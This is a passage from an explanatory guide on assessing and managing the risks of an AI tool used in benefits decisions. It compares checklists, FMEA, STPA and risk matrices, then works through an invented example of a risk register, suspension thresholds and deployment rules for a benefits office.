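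Government Communications provides better questions for assessing these risks, in six categories: quality assurance, mismatches between tool and task, perceptions and emotions, workflow, ethics, and overreliance on technology. Under quality assurance, it asks whether time pressure could stop people from checking outputs, and whether managers might cut a team because of what they assume the tool can do. The Assist team listed more than 100 possible risks and chose 33 to monitor, based on how likely and severe it expected them to be. It does not report how many of the 33 later caused harm, so its experience shows that the exercise is manageable but not that it finds the right risks.

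Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), advises providers to list a system's components, then the threats to each, then the risks that follow. Its guide addresses providers because the AI Act requires them to run a risk management system. In AESIA's example, a tool recommends employees for promotion, and training data with too few people from one group could lead it to discriminate. A deployer could use the same method if it also counted the reviewer, the screen and the queue as components.

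### Finding failures that a list of questions misses

A list of questions covers only what its writers thought of, usually one subject at a time. Engineers have two methods that instead trace how the work is done.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines how each step of a process could fail, why, and with what result. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies it to medical AI, and scores each failure for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how likely it is to escape detection. The worst band for detection starts where more than 20% of failures go unnoticed, and the benefits office's reviewers miss 38% of the tool's errors. A project team that assumed its reviewers were careful might choose a much better score and conclude that the risk was small.

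FMEA can take a long time for a complex process. It is also designed to find individual steps that fail, so it can miss harm that occurs when everyone does roughly what the organisation expects.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is better suited to that problem. Analysts draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each person receives. They then ask how an action could be missing, wrong or too late, and why someone might act that way. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes STPA as a way to cover organisational, human and operational causes that methods such as FMEA leave out.

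The head of the benefits office controls staffing, and her main feedback is the override rate. Because it matches the tool's error rate, she believes the checks are working and cuts the team from 20 to five. The remaining reviewers can properly check only a quarter of the files. If they perform as before on those and approve the rest unread, the override rate falls to just over 1%, which she could take as evidence that the tool has improved. Asking "Is there a human in the loop?" would not reveal the problem, because the office still has reviewers.

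*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to Avola, software that uses written welfare rules to help a Dutch city's caseworkers decide who is eligible for benefits. The city describes Avola in its public algorithm register. Eight people from the city, civil society organisations and municipal ombudsmen's offices helped map how the system works and who governs it. Their input let the researchers identify hazards that were not visible from the register alone, including wrongful denial of benefits, declining system performance and people being unable to contest wrong decisions.

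De Troya and colleagues compared STPA with a public register, so their study does not show that STPA would work better than a thorough list of questions. They did not include the software's developers, and the ombudsmen and civil society organisations stood in for applicants. Still, an ombudsman hears from people whose complaints were not resolved, and a project team working alone would probably not know about those complaints.

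### Scoring the same risk as 4 or 20

The UK Government asks organisations to score each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, then multiply the two scores. A likelihood score of 1 ("rare") means below 5%, 2 means 5% to 20%, 3 means 20% to 50%, 4 means 50% to 80%, and 5 ("almost certain") means above 80%. The guidance does not specify what the percentages refer to or what period they cover.

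The benefits office sends out 380 wrong decisions in every 10,000, a final error rate of 3.8%. Suppose it rates the impact of a wrong decision as 4.

| What the office counts | Chance of at least one wrong decision | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One application | 3.8% | 1 | 4 |
| One reviewer's 25 applications in a day | 62% | 4 | 16 |
| All 10,000 applications in a month | Almost 100% | 5 | 20 |

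All three rows describe the same office and the same errors. A manager who wanted the project approved could choose the first row, and the arithmetic would still be correct.

Using one unit would make scores comparable, but very different numbers of errors could still get the same score. If the office counts errors per application, rates of 0.1% and 4.9% are both "rare", although the first means 10 wrong decisions a month and the second means 490. If it counts them per month, two expected wrong decisions and 2,000 would both score 5.

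The impact scale has a similar problem. The UK Government rates an added cost to citizens of less than £1,000 as negligible and one of £20,000 to £100,000 as major, but doesn't specify whether this is the cost to one citizen or to all of them combined. If a wrong refusal cost a family £600, the impact would score 1 for one family but 4 for 120 families combined. A delay of more than 24 hours counts as catastrophic, so a payment two days late gets the same score as one two months late.

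AESIA's scale is smaller, with three levels of probability and five of impact. In its example, a leak of employees' personal data scores 12 out of 15 (3 × 4). The organisation accepts no score above 4, so it adds access controls, which reduce the score to 4. With that threshold, a harm with an impact of 4 is acceptable if somebody rates it "unlikely". AESIA acknowledges that the ratings are qualitative and subjective, so a reviewer's manager and a rejected applicant might reasonably disagree about whether a harm is unlikely.

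### Criticism of risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid that combines likelihood and impact scores. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes 24 problems with these matrices and recommends abandoning them. The scores are ordinal, so they rank risks without measuring the distance between them. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying it by a likelihood score has no clear meaning.

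A matrix can even put risks in the wrong order. Krisper gives an example from Cox and colleagues in which one fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. A military risk matrix rates the first as medium and the second as high, although the first spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. An office could make the same mistake by ranking one dramatic case in the newspapers above a minor fault in the income rule that wrongly refuses 40 people a month.

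Krisper also criticises FMEA for multiplying its three scores, since a better detection score can greatly lower the total without making the hazard any less severe. This objection seems too strong where errors are caught and corrected in time, because a refusal that a reviewer reverses before the letter goes out does little harm. But it is a good objection to any detection score that nobody has measured.

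Instead of a risk matrix, Krisper prefers to estimate a range for each quantity, simulate many possible outcomes and compare the resulting losses with what the organisation will accept. An office would find this harder than filling in a matrix, and numbers based on guesses can look more certain than they are. Krisper also concedes that quantitative methods can miss a cause of risk just as easily. A matrix is still of some use for deciding which of 100 possible risks to study first, but the office should not use one to decide whether to deploy a system when it can count the people affected.

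### Reporting the number of people harmed

A usable estimate specifies the event, the group and the period. The benefits office could write: "Of the 10,000 applications we decide each month, we expect to refuse 120 wrongly and grant 260 wrongly." Readers can see what the office is counting, and a board member can ask whether 120 wrongful refusals a month is too many.

The estimate should come with a range. Suppose auditors check 150 randomly chosen refusals a month for five months and find that 30 of the 750 were wrong. At that 4% error rate, 120 of the 3,000 refusals the office issues each month would be wrong, but the true number could plausibly be from about 85 to 170.

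The office also needs to describe what happens to the families it wrongly refuses. If a quarter of them fall behind with their rent, that is an expected 30 families a month. If only 18 of the 120 win an appeal, the other 102 never receive the money unless the office finds the mistake itself. Both figures are more useful to the board than an impact score of 4, and the two harms may need different treatments, such as emergency payments for families in arrears and audits that reopen old refusals.

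### Choosing treatments

The UK Government distinguishes four ways to treat a risk: avoidance, limitation, transference and acceptance. The office avoids a risk by not using the tool for self-employed applicants. It limits a risk by capping the number of applications per reviewer. It transfers all or part of a risk when the provider agrees to pay to correct the tool's faults. It accepts the remaining risk if it is within the limit the office has set.

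Transference needs particular care. The government describes it as shifting responsibility to the third parties best placed to manage a risk, but one of the transference treatments it suggests is telling users that they must verify outputs and use them at their own risk. A reviewer with less than four minutes per file is not well placed to manage the risk of a wrong refusal.

AESIA points out that transferring a risk is by nature a way to manage risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act concerns risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A payment from the provider may cover the office's costs, but the family has still gone a month without rent money.

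An organisation's risk appetite is the amount of risk it is willing to accept. The UK Government recommends that a department's board approve its risk appetite, and offers five levels from "averse" to "eager". An organisation with a "minimal" appetite for unfairness may still use AI where the chance of harm is low, if the project is essential and it takes significant steps, "such as human-in-the-loop". The benefits office could claim to have taken such steps without knowing what share of errors its reviewers catch. It would be harder to claim without evidence that it had met a limit such as "no more than 150 wrong refusals a month".

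The government also recommends a response plan, which it calls important but often overlooked. For the benefits office, the plan would cover how to find everyone affected by a fault, who can authorise back payments and how soon families would receive them.

### A risk register for the benefits office

A risk register lists each risk with its controls and the person responsible for it. This one has a row for each of the five ways oversight can fail. The last column gives the value at which the office suspends the tool. The values are invented for this example.

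| Failure | Cause | Warning sign | Harm | Control | Measure | Accountable owner | Suspend use if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | The tool is usually right and reviewers see its answer first | Quick approvals with the payslip unopened | 190 wrong recommendations a month take effect | Reviewers enter the income before they see the tool's figure | Seeded errors corrected, out of 100 | Review manager | 47 or fewer |
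| Restricted agency | Too many cases, or penalties for overriding | Notes that disagree with an approved recommendation | Errors that staff have noticed still go out | Daily limit of 25 cases; no penalty before a manager reads the file | Review minutes available per case | Head of the office | Below 12 for a week |
| Unclear accountability | An owner leaves or a contract omits a duty | Office and provider pass complaints back and forth | Known faults continue | A named owner and deputy for each decision | People on duty who can stop the tool | Head of the office | None |
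| No traceability | Vague letters or incomplete records | Few appeals, or appeals that cannot name a mistake | Families cannot contest a wrong refusal | Letters that give the figures, the tool's role and the way to appeal | Refusals that auditors cannot reconstruct, out of 150 | Appeals manager | 8 or more |
| Unnoticed operating errors | An update or a change in the data | Refusals rise for one group | The same mistake affects many families | Test every update on past cases | Wrong refusals found by audit, out of 150 | Systems manager | 12 or more |

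The office should be able to justify each value. Reviewers wrongly override 190 correct recommendations a month, so they must correct more than 190 of the 500 wrong ones, or 38%, to reduce the total number of wrong decisions. If they correct 47 of 100 seeded errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 38%, and the office can no longer be confident that the review does more good than harm.

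The office expects the audit to find six wrong refusals in 150. It would find 12 or more by chance in only about one month in 50, so a threshold of 12 would rarely cause a false alarm. But if an update doubled the number of wrong refusals, a single month's audit would reach 12 only about half the time. The systems manager should therefore investigate a smaller rise, or a cluster of similar errors, before the number reaches 12.

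The office should also define in advance what suspension means, because a manager facing a backlog of 5,000 applications will be tempted to treat 47 as close enough to 48. It could stop using the tool for refusals but keep it for grants, to avoid the backlog that a complete stop would cause.

### Deciding whether to deploy

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a series of five gates for deciding whether to automate a job. The three work at Santander bank's AI laboratory, but their proposal is not the bank's policy. At the first gate, automation must bring a net benefit of at least 15%. The other four limit the loss of unwritten expertise, the loss of resilience, exposure to regulation and damage to trust. A job that fails a gate stays with people, or people and AI share it. A final check catches jobs that narrowly pass every gate but carry too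 much risk overall.

The gates prevent a large saving from compensating for a serious risk, which a single total score would allow. The exact limits are less well supported, because Rodríguez Arias and colleagues set the weights by consensus within the laboratory and applied the method only to simplified job profiles. One possible outcome is that AI does the work while people supervise, in which case the benefits office still has to find out whether the supervision works.

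Using its own measurements, the office could apply these rules in order:

1. Refuse the tool if its use would be unlawful, if staff could not stop it or reconstruct its decisions, or if it would do more serious harm than the existing process and no restriction would prevent that.
2. Run a trial beside the existing process if the office does not know how often the tool is wrong on its own cases, or how many of those errors its reviewers catch.
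3. Restrict the tool if the unacceptable harm falls on a group of applicants or a type of decision that the office can exclude.
4. Deploy the tool if even the upper end of the estimated harm is within the board's limit, the people most exposed to harm are no worse off than before, and staff have shown in a test that they can suspend it.

The trial needs two stages. In the first, staff decide applications as usual without seeing the tool's recommendations, and auditors compare both the decisions and the recommendations with the right answers. This measures the tool's error rate but not over-reliance. In the second stage, reviewers work with the tool on copies of closed cases, some containing deliberate errors. The office should have people outside the project run the evaluation. The UK Government recommends independent testers partly because a team that has already spent money on a system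 may be reluctant to give it up.

The tool should be compared with the existing process, because that process makes mistakes too. The comparison should count wrong refusals separately, because a total error rate can hide an increase in them. Suppose staff working without the tool would make 1,000 wrong decisions a month, including 90 wrong refusals, and would need twice as many people to do the work. The tool and its reviewers make 380 wrong decisions, but they wrongly refuse 30 more families than staff would without the tool. The office would make fewer errors overall and leave more families without rent money.

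Suppose staff alone would wrongly refuse 140 people a month, and the board's limit is 150. The office's estimate of 120 is below both figures, but the upper end of its range is 170, so the office does not yet meet the fourth rule. It could have a second person independently check all 3,000 refusals, at 15 minutes each. This would take six more reviewers, not counting the time needed to settle disagreements. If the second check removed half of the wrong refusals, about 60 would remain, or 85 at the upper end.

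The office could also restrict the tool to grants and let staff decide the other 3,000 applications unaided. That would also need six more reviewers, so the office should run a trial to find out which option leaves fewer families wrongly refused. If it can afford neither, it should keep the existing process or look for a better tool. Deploying anyway in the hope that the true number is nearer 85 than 170 would defeat the purpose of the board's limit.

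### Monitoring and reassessing

Each owner in the register needs a regular time to report. According to Government Communications, the Assist team met for 45 minutes every fortnight solely to discuss risks, with one person responsible for each category of risk. The benefits office could hold a similar meeting after each monthly audit. Where the law requires an impact assessment, the office can use the register to keep that assessment up to date.

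Some changes should trigger a reassessment before the next meeting. The UK Government mentions updates to the model, changes in the data and shifts in how people use the system. The office should also reassess if the provider discloses a new fault, if the law changes, or if a serious mistake reaches an applicant.

Staffing should be on the list too, even though cutting it doesn't change the software. If the team were cut to five reviewers and they approved the files they had no time to check, they would correct only about 78 of the tool's 500 errors. They would also wrongly change about 48 correct recommendations, so wrong decisions would rise from 380 to about 470 a month. The head of the office can calculate this before she approves the cut. A jump in applications has a similar effect, since 12,500 a month would leave the full team with 12 minutes for each.

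After a suspension, the office should restart the tool only once it has found the cause and tested the correction on the cases that went wrong. Someone other than the manager responsible for the backlog should approve the restart. The first month's audit should be larger than usual, for example 300 refusals instead of 150, to give the auditors a better chance of noticing if the correction has failed.
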